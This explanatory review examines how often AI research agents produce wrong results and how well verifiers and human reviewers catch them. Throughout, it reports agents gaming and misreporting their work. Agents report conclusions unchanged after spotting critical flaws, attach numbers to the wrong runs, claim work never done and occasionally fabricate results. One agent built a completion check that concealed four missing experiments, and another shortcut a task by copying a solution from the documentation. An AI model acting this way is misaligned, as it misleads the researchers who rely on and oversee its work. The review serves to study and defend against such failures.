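# When can AI research run without human checking? Reliability, verification and the remaining human role

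## What is human checking for in AI-run research?

In AI-run research, agents do most of the work that a scientist or engineer would otherwise do. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. It suggests an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and writes up the result. Human checking is whatever people do to that work before anyone relies on it, from reading every line of code to glancing at the final number. Agents now produce results faster than people can read them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate that they would need months to review what their agents wrote in a few weeks. Checking serves several purposes at once, and whether people could safely stop depends on what those purposes are.

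### The research loop

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to make a small model that sorts pictures into categories reach 96% accuracy in as few seconds of training as possible. The agent proposes a change, such as a higher learning rate, which makes training adjust the model more at each step. It edits the training program, runs it, and measures the time and accuracy. If the program reached 96% faster than the best version so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code. Then it proposes another change to the best version. This cycle of proposing changes, testing them and building on the improvements is the research loop.

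Real loops look much like this. In Karpathy's (2026) *autoresearch*, a bare version, the agent may edit a single file, each training run lasts five minutes, and about 100 experiments fit into a night. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that one two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. That gain is decent evidence that the 20 changes were not all flukes, but they were tested together, so it doesn't show which ones helped. The picture-sorting task is real too. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, set agents to work on a public image-classifier program with a 96% accuracy requirement. In 97 trials, the agents kept four changes and cut the training time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds.

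Errors can enter at any stage of the cycle, starting with the proposal. If the agent raises the learning rate and shrinks the model in the same edit, a faster run doesn't show what effect the learning rate had. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge they had calibrated against human experts to catalogue failures in 800 agent runs on tasks from published science. In about half of the runs, the agent claimed to test a hypothesis that its experiment did not test.

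Humans also check the code, which may differ from the change the agent described. Even code that matches the description is only one of many programs that could implement the same idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many independent programs for each written idea. Across 18 classification tasks, the programs with the best development scores beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 accuracy points in the two agent set-ups, while newly written programs for the same ideas beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference between the selected and new programs, which was only about 0.03 points on the typical task. A good score is therefore usually evidence for the idea as well as the code, but occasionally only for the code.

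The run can fall short of the plan. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can rediscover known findings, describes agents that try a handful of samples when the question needs a full experiment, and agents that write scripts but never run them. The score can also mislead. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that a loop optimizing a single number can raise it by changing the random seed, which fixes a program's chance choices, or by narrowing the validation data. In the running example, a lucky seed gets the model to 96% a second early, and the agent attributes the speedup to the learning rate. The agent can also overgeneralize from a correct result, concluding that higher learning rates speed up training in general after trying only one of them on one small model.

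Mistakes in kept changes matter more than mistakes in discarded ones, which waste a run and perhaps lose an idea, because kept changes stay in the program. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an algorithm that commits any change that beats the current champion's score and makes the result the new champion. The agent followed this rule through roughly 100 experiments on the design of an image model. Suppose that, under such a rule, a lucky random seed gives a higher learning rate an unusually fast time, so the agent keeps it. Every later proposal then has to beat a time that the program cannot normally reach, and the agent discards sound improvements worth less than a second. It also tunes later changes around the new learning rate and records in its notes that higher rates help.

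Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAR* that mistakes carry forward in a similar way among agents that write robot control programs and save code and notes from each finished task for the next. Useful saved skills raised success on later tasks, but the agents also carried saved wrong beliefs into those tasks. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, one model succeeded 46.9% of the time with no saved material, 42.4% with material it had saved itself and 60.6% with material another model had saved. The 4.5-point drop is small and may have causes other than saved mistakes, but the gap between the two sets of saved material suggests that later success depends heavily on what a loop saves.

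### Accepting and rejecting

A verifier is the person, program or AI model that decides whether to accept an output. A false accept is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false reject is a sound output that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an automatic verifier for scientific computing tasks. Two annotators judged 200 cases, half sound and half wrong, and the researchers compared the verifier's decisions with the final human labels.

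| | Output is sound | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | Correct accept: 98 | False accept: 2 |
| **Verifier rejects** | False reject: 2 | Correct reject: 98 |

The detection rate here is 98 out of 100, but the share of accepted work that is wrong also depends on how much wrong work arrives. Suppose only 4 in every 100 proposed changes help, about the share that the image-classifier agents kept. A verifier with the error rates in the table would accept 3.92 of the 4 good changes and 1.92 of the 96 bad ones, so about a third of the changes it accepted would be bad.

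Stricter selection lets through fewer bad ideas but also rejects some good ones. In their study of implementations, Ning and colleagues allowed the selection rule to keep the baseline instead of always promoting the best-looking idea. Promotions of harmful ideas fell by half, from 33.3% to 16.7% of tasks in one set-up and from 22.2% to 11.1% in the other, but the rule also rejected a helpful idea on 27.8% and 16.7% of tasks respectively. A verifier that rejected everything would catch every wrong output but be useless, so *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the goal in two parts. The aim is to maximise the detection rate, Pr[V = Reject | output wrong], while keeping Pr[V = Reject | output sound] at or below τ, where V is the verifier's decision and τ is a small tolerance.

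Papers differ on what "false negative" means. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* uses it for a sound solution that the verifier rejects, while *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, uses it for a flaw that the verifier misses. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

### Three levels of checking

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep making progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Faced with material for 45 potential papers, the researchers distinguished three levels at which anyone can establish trust in a result.

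Mechanical checks include proof checkers, automated tests and reruns of a computation. In the training example, a mechanical check would run the edited program again with ten other seeds and time it from outside. Such a check is very strong on the question it covers, but it cannot settle whether the right thing was proved or computed.

AI agents can judge some of the remaining questions. For example, an agent with no memory of the work can read the edit and assess whether the learning rate explains the speed-up, or compare a claim with earlier papers. These reviews are easy to repeat, but the reviewing agent may have the same blind spots as the agent that did the work. People can judge the same questions, but are limited by their time and expertise.

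When a check at one of the lower levels fails, agents can catch the failure before people do. In one of the projects, agents built a program that checked certificates for mathematical bounds, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Before any person had looked, a later audit by agents found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the old bounds survived a recheck, and a new campaign certified 203. None of the withdrawn bounds turned out to be false, although the checker had accepted bad justifications for them.

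### What a reviewer does

Reviewing an agent's work involves at least four jobs, which are easy to confuse because the same person tends to do them all in one sitting.

The most familiar is finding mistakes. Does the code make the change that the agent described? Did the timer start at the right moment?

A reviewer also checks that the result answers the question asked, because an agent can get every calculation right and still answer a different one. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to learn from example data how to solve certain equations. For one equation, the task's documentation happened to state the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data and achieved an error near zero. The engineer with the slow model could have a milder version of this problem. As Karpathy points out, a loop with a fixed time budget finds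 the best model for the machine it runs on, so someone who wanted faster training on different hardware would get a model chosen for the wrong machine.

Judging a result's importance is another separate task. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Entrants had brought the record down from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds when an AI system cut it to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level code, according to *Aster* (2026). The contest had earlier produced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that developers later used to train the large model Kimi K2. The contest measures both contributions in seconds, so its results could not show that Muon would matter far outside it.

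Last, a person or an institution takes responsibility for the result by deciding to use it and answering for it if it fails. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) proposes a sensible test for AI in peer review. Reviewers may use a criticism that a model wrote only if they have assessed it independently, agree with it and can defend it.

If agents almost never made mistakes, checking for mistakes would no longer be worth the effort, but the other jobs would be harder to eliminate. A more capable agent may guess better what the engineer meant, but it cannot recover a requirement that the engineer never had in mind. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) therefore leaves researchers to define the problem and its acceptable trade-offs, and to determine how broadly the conclusions apply. Reliability does even less to ensure importance, since a flawless loop would produce trivial truths as readily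 as valuable ones. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) raises the possibility of making a machine responsible for verification and a single human expert responsible for judging significance. Gusev and Bernal Neira leave open whether agents could eventually judge importance too. They would compare agents' judgments with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated a result, which is a reasonable test but measures something different from an error rate.

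It is hard to say whether someone must check AI-run research to be responsible for it. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) holds that only people who are able to check the work can bear responsibility for it. If that is right, someone who stops checking but keeps signing off has not taken responsibility. Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that a person or an institution must answer for acting on a review, but they propose having experts audit a random sample of the claims that agents accepted and publish the error rate. An institution could then answer for a process whose error rate it knows, much as a manufacturer answers for parts it didn't inspect individually. This seems enough for thousands of small, reversible training changes, but much less so for a single expensive decision, because an average error rate reveals little about any one case.

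Some of these jobs can also move to the start of the work. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, people wrote the research brief, gave the agent access to the literature, pointed out when progress had stalled and moved the work to a harder benchmark, but they never chose a hypothesis or interpreted a result. People in other projects may move the opposite way, towards verifying experiments that agents designed. This complicates any scale for measuring how automated research has become.

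### Three routes to dropping human review

If a loop produces W wrong outputs and the verifier detects a fraction d of them, W × (1 − d) wrong results get through. Human review raises d, so doing without it requires either a lower W or another way of achieving a high d.

Fewer errors would directly reduce W. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways automation could reduce the need for oversight, which it defines as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The paper also notes that automated researchers can generate far more work to review. Because W is a count, it can rise even as the error rate falls. A loop that halves its error rate but runs ten times as many experiments produces five times as many wrong outputs.

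Self-verification means that AI systems supply d, by checking their own work or each other's. They must act on the flaws they notice. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues analysed, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. Software around the agent could prevent some of these cases by rejecting the report until either the result or the claim changes, but it could not fix a flaw that went unnoticed. As *Theorist Toolbox* points out, a verifier's failure to refute a claim does not certify it, and a faulty step will pass if both the proposing and the verifying system judge it correct.

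In external checks that take little effort, d comes from something the agents do not control, such as a proof checker, a rerun or a clock. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a discovery is trustworthy when a verifier decides what counts, rather than the model's own judgment. In the image-classifier loop, a script outside the editable program did the timing. Across 1,197 trials on that task and two others, people chose no proposals, overrode no scores and repaired no failed runs. They had set the metric, the accuracy requirement and the list of files the agents could touch beforehand. Outsiders can check few projects this well. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces that someone else would need to reproduce a run.

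## How often is AI-produced research wrong, and which errors are hard to see?

Audits from 2025 and 2026 found serious faults in between under 2% and 84% of the AI-produced work. The rate varied with the size of the agents' tasks, how strictly the auditors judged the results and which models did the work. Whether human review can be dropped also depends on which errors a reader could notice, since a program that crashes can be rejected without a reviewer.

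### Measured error rates

The first systems to take research from idea to manuscript failed often. Beel and colleagues tested one of them, the AI Scientist, in 2025. Five of its twelve experiments failed to run, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

A year later, in *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a pipeline of agents for 417 hours, and it wrote 166 papers on AI topics. Volunteer reviewers assessed 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw outputs. They flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%), such as results they could not verify or methods that differed from the code. Although 95 papers had at least two reviews, at most eight were flagged by more than one reviewer. Either reviewers missed problems that others saw, or some flags were mistaken.

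In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three off-the-shelf coding agents. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, for a total of 117 papers across the three agents. Two of the researchers together checked every paper against the files behind it.

| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
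|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its results or code | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex reported its work most faithfully, but that work was often a small pilot study, which Codex described as one. A system that rarely misreports its work may therefore still run inadequate experiments.

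*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine agents on a harder task. Each agent wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the original scientists had proposed. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, compared the 135 submissions with their code and logs, and failed 114 (84%) on integrity. The judge found that 90 submissions didn't match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 included claims of work that the agent never completed.

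This is close to the roughly 80% that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 for coding agents on an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, but the similarity doesn't mean that agents haven't improved. A submission to *Into the Unknown* failed if it broke even one integrity criterion, and results varied widely between agents. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

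GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026, *Beyond fabrication*) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions to see how much the choice of judge mattered. Claude also found the fewest failures among OpenAI's agents, but it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The gap between the agents therefore looks more trustworthy than the 84% figure.

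Errors are much rarer in small, well-specified tasks. In *ReproBridge* (2026), agents attempted 409 tasks based on eight machine-learning papers, and two people verified the outcomes. They found 33 invalid outcomes (8.1%) when agents used the papers' raw code and six (1.5%) when agents used a refined version of the same material. Errors are more common in tasks designed to tempt agents to cut corners. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites one such test, SciIntegrity-Bench, in which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. A lab would have to measure its own error rate on the kind of work it does.

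### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether agents had invented their numbers, as commentators often say of failures like those in *Into the Unknown*. In the judge's individual verdicts, which they examined first, submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those against hard-coded results. Typical failures were small departures from the record. One agent reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when its logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds after running nine.

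The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and the remaining six did not appear in the files at all. The share of unsupported numbers in this sample, 53 out of 211, is not an error rate because the sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for the sampling, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong result.

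| What the agent reported | Where the value occurs in its files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The final fidelity of the baseline |
| Average error over three seeds | The error for a single seed |
| Error of 0.144 for a control | The error of a different arm of the experiment |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum gates | A log line timing one step at 1.57 seconds |

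The obvious automatic check is to search the files for each reported number. On this sample, it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, so it caught about 6% of them. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so the search finds it. Most other wrong numbers also pass, because agents save thousands of values and papers round them to a few digits. When the researchers shifted reported values slightly to make them wrong, about 88% still matched a value in the files.

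That last figure also weakens the case that misattribution is more common than invention. An invented number would often match some unrelated entry by chance, and an annotator could then count it as misattributed. The 1.57 in the table may be such a coincidence. Cases like the fidelity score are better evidence of misattribution, because the file holds the same quantity for the baseline. Either way, the number doesn't support the claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that software should insert values directly from result files, which would give agents fewer chances to make either mistake.

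### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a provenance checker, a program that tests whether a paper attaches a number to the right result. It uses fixed rules, not an AI model.

The checker extracts each number from the paper along with the surrounding words, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the agent's result files for entries that round to the same value. The paper itself, the code and the agent's notes don't count as evidence, because the agent may have just written the same number there again.

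Next, the checker scores how well each matching entry fits the claim. If C is the set of meaningful words around the number and E is the set of words in the entry's name, line and file path, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

If the claim has ten such words, the entry has four, and they share three, the union contains 11 words and the score is 3 / (√11 × √10), or about 0.29. Long, generic descriptions score lower because they enlarge the union.

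A claim can still score well by chance if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly altered values. For a reported value of 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the claim only if the claim's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

In one paper, an agent reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487 and gave it a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker did not certify the claim. The human annotators agreed with both outcomes.

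Across the labelled sample, the checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. It wrongly accepted only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. Of the 126 numbers it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so treating a missing certificate as a rejection would produce many false rejects.

The researchers examined 37 of these misses. In 13, the checker had found the right entry but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and the words describing the others diluted the overlap. In six, neighbouring results had such similar names that decoys matched equally well. In the remaining 18, another entry scored higher than the right one. None of these causes is related to whether the claim is true, so an uncertified number needs a closer look but is not evidence of an error.

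This limits how much work the checker can save. On submissions held out for the final test, it certified an estimated 23% of the numbers, leaving the rest for someone else to trace. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Certifying a number also doesn't establish that the experiment behind it was sound.

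The checker revealed a gap in the AI judge's coverage. Claude Opus 5.5's submissions scored almost as well with the judge as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but the checker certified 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. The judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, and applied them mostly to headline results. Opus 5.5 may have reported those results correctly and been careless with the other numbers, but the researchers would need more labelled examples to confirm this.

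### Flaws in the method

Even a number taken from the right run can mislead if the experiment was badly designed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four design flaws in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

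To study how two AI research systems choose benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed in random order. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the researchers added the best previous score for each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18% to 47%. A reader of either system's paper would see a respectable set of benchmarks and have no reason to suspect how the system had chosen them.

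To test for data leakage, in which information from the test set enters training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method scoring well above 80% or 70%, respectively, must therefore have done something improper. Neither system leaked test data into training, but AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own in five of its 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in two runs. Three of the five AI Scientist v2 runs reported 100% accuracy. Some of the resulting papers did not mention that the data had been changed.

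To test for metric misuse, the researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would look better. Neither system systematically picked the better-looking measure, and their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that measure first, and usually reported both when the order was reversed.

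Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Choosing a study by its test score makes the reported score too optimistic. The researchers took five finished candidate studies and swapped their test scores so that the study with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 never selected that study before the swap, but selected it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

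These systems ran on models that are now old, so the rates are probably a poor guide to current agents. The second half of the study remains more relevant. For each flaw, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to tell them apart. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the flawed projects, up from 47%, and wrongly rejected 30% of the sound ones, down from 44%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5% from a 2026 version of the work.

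Access to the records clearly helped, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest. The largest gain was for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, but the researchers had inserted those flaws into the code and logs by hand, and naturally occurring leaks may be subtler. A verifier that rejects 30% of sound work would also create a lot of extra checking.

Outsiders often lack the records needed to check a system's work. In an August 2026 survey of 24 systems, Ding and colleagues found that developers had released code for 83% but seeds or traces for only 38%. Developers disclosed how results were selected for 67% of the systems and reported any check that an idea was new for 38%. One person labelled the systems from the full texts, and a second relabelled ten of them from their abstracts. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released material but on only 60% of those for selection and novelty,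 so the rates for selection and novelty are rough. The researchers did not test whether the released code still runs.

Someone who has only the code can rerun an experiment, but will often get a slightly different number. Without the seed, they can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or the agent copied its figure from another run. They also need the traces to count the attempts that came before the reported one and to see whether the agent switched to an easier dataset. The released code may also be a later version than the one that produced the result.

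### Errors by visibility

For the purposes of review, it helps to sort errors by what they leave behind.

Some errors crash the program, such as a missing file or a model that doesn't fit in memory. These leave no result to misread. Software can detect the crash and have the agent try again, so these errors use computing time but need hardly any human attention.

Other errors leave a result that looks odd. An accuracy of 100% is suspicious on most tests, and impossible to achieve honestly when a fifth of the labels are wrong. A reference to a nonexistent paper also looks odd to anyone who tries to look it up. But confirming an error can take work. *Science at LLM Speed* (2026) describes how the organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, screened submissions for invented references. Their software flagged some real papers by mistake, and at least three people reviewed every confirmed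 case. What looks odd also depends on what the reader knows, and someone who didn't know about the flipped labels might have admired the perfect score.

The most troublesome errors leave a plausible result. A misattributed number, for example, has the right size and number of digits. References can also look plausible but be wrong. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from mid-2025 models and found few fabrications but many mismatches. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built a completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though the four experiments were missing.

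Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Seven errors got past every reviewer, and all seven were deletions of information. An agent makes the same kind of error when it tests its method on only part of the data and doesn't report this.

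How much human review a research loop needs depends on how many of its errors look plausible, because simple filters can remove most of the others. Suppose a loop produces 100 wrong outputs, of which 60 crash, 25 look odd and 15 look fine. Automatic checks could reject the 85 that crash or look odd. If a better agent stopped writing code that crashes, wrong outputs would fall from 100 to 40, but the same 15 would still get through the checks, so the need for human review would not change.

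Progress could make things worse if agents learn to turn visible failures into plausible-looking results. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when its experiments failed, which is far harder to deal with than a crash.

It is also hard to tell from reviews how many plausible errors remain. Tang and colleagues found integrity flags in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper the lowest rating, but in 2.0% of those that gave the highest rating any paper received. Better papers may have contained fewer errors, but reviewers may also have marked papers down after finding a problem, or checked less carefully when a paper convinced them.

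*Science at LLM Speed* describes this problem in a project that used agents to study improvisation in live music. After an earlier attempt had failed on 44 unseen recordings, the author wrote a new method, with a warning against dividing performances at fixed ninety-second boundaries. The agents' code used those boundaries anyway. The loop kept producing reports, and the author put two draft articles online and sent friends listening assignments based on them. Nothing had alerted the author to the contradiction, which only someone comparing the code with the written method could see.

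## How much do human reviewers catch, and how fast can they work?

An automated checker only needs to match human reviewers to replace them. In experiments, human reviewers missed most of the serious errors that researchers had planted in papers. People also work far more slowly than agents, and may check less carefully when the agents are usually right.

### Planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers add known errors to a paper, because nobody knows how many a real paper already contains. *The Peer Review Process* (2024) describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The median reviewer found two of them, and nobody found more than five.

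A larger *BMJ* trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps. It used three published reports of randomised trials, disguised and with nine major and five minor errors added to each. The 609 reviewers who agreed to take part received a day of training, a self-teaching package or no training. On the second paper, the trained groups averaged 2.96 and 3.14 major errors found, against 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

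In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), three papers each contained nine major errors. Across all three groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of them per paper, or 29% to 33%.

These reviewers were better at judging whole papers than at finding individual errors. Even in the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, and some reviewers may have stopped looking once they found one. The high rejection rate is less reassuring for papers with fewer errors. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each of nine errors will notice at least one 96% of the time, but will miss the error 70% of the time if the paper has only one.

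More reviewers catch more errors. If three people each had a 30% chance of finding any given error, and missed errors independently, together they would find about 66% of them. Real panels probably find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

The trial covered only one type of medical study, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in research, which could have made them either more or less careful. AI reviewers have scored higher on other planted-error tests, but those tests used different papers and errors. Litvak's best system found 71 of 100 errors, and the strongest systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found 57% to 73% of subtle ones.

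### Two committees, one paper

Another way to test reviewers is to have two groups judge the same paper. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the second.

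| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts 22.7% of papers by lottery. The committees would then disagree on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review.

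Much of this disagreement is about taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

y<sub>ij</sub> = f<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>,

where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's general generosity and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, shared judgment therefore explains 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or half, of the variation in scores. In 2021, when the organisers asked senior committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement.

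In other cases, the committees disagreed because one found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered them fatally flawed. A panel of several experts can therefore miss a serious error.

These results make agreement with human decisions a poor target for an automated checker. A program that perfectly copied one committee would still disagree with the other on about a quarter of papers. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references in each would agree, but for a bad reason. Testing a checker on known errors is a better way to judge whether it can replace people.

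### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to approve a usually reliable machine's output without checking it properly. *Research with AI Agents* describes it as well documented but gives no figure for its size. An anecdote from the *BMJ* trial illustrates how expectations can affect effort. Some reviewers discovered that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder.

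Detection could also fall among diligent reviewers when errors are rare, because most warning signs are then false alarms. Suppose a warning sign, such as an unusually smooth curve, appears in 80% of wrong results and 5% of sound ones. If 200 of every 1,000 results are wrong, the sign appears in 160 wrong results and 40 sound ones, so it is usually worth investigating. If only two of every 1,000 are wrong, about 97% of the warnings are false alarms. A reviewer who investigates dozens of them and finds nothing may reasonably start to ignore the sign and miss the next real error.

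Fewer errors would still usually be an improvement, even if reviewers caught a smaller share of them. Suppose the number of wrong results per 1,000 falls from 100 to 10, while the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70% to 20%. The number of errors that get through drops from 30 to 8, but the reviewer now catches only 2 errors instead of 70, for perhaps the same amount of reading. A lab that assumed the detection rate was still 70% would expect only 3 errors to get through. It could measure the actual rate by planting known errors among the agents' results, as the *BMJ* researchers did with papers.

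### Three decisions per project

People may be more useful making a few important decisions than trying to read everything. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow like this in 280 runs of AI-assisted social science. Agents proposed questions, designed studies and wrote papers, while prewritten code processed the data and ran the statistics. A person made three decisions, called gates. They chose the research question, approved the identification strategy (the reasoning for why a comparison shows cause and not just correlation) and decided whether to publish. They made the first two decisions before they could see the final estimates.

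The alternative workflow used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompts for the reasoning agents the two workflows shared. In the alternative, though, the model wrote its own analysis code, and the project moved between stages without human approval. The main experiment ran each workflow 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs in total. Three experts assessed the outcomes.

| Outcome | Gates and prewritten code | Neither |
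|---|---|---|
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification strategy | 65% | 31% |
| Claims consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |

The improvement is large, but the 16% failure rate leaves out some unsound runs. Even with the gates, 35% of runs lacked a credible identification strategy.

This comparison also can't separate the effect of the human decisions from that of the prewritten code, so the researchers ran 80 more projects on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination.

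| Failure rate | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Adding gates reduced the number of failed runs from seven to four with prewritten code, and from 14 to nine with AI-written code. Differences this small could be due to chance. Using prewritten code reduced failures more than adding gates did, so human decisions probably account for the smaller part of the improvement in the main experiment.

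In one project, agents tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with city dwellers. A test written in advance showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect. The agents' early drafts played this problem down, but it became more prominent in later rounds of review, and a person refused to publish the study. The workflow without gates could not reject a study, so the difference between the two workflows may come partly from stopping bad papers rather than writing better ones.

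Zhu and colleagues expected the full workflow to help most with data that the model had rarely seen in training, but their results only partly fit that expectation. The failure rate fell furthest, from 88% to 16%, on Qing-dynasty population registers, for which a search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, returned only two results. Among the other three datasets, however, the one with the fewest publications improved the least.

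The experiment used one model in one field. The researchers didn't measure how long people spent at the gates or what they looked at, so the results can't show how much human time it takes to prevent each failure.

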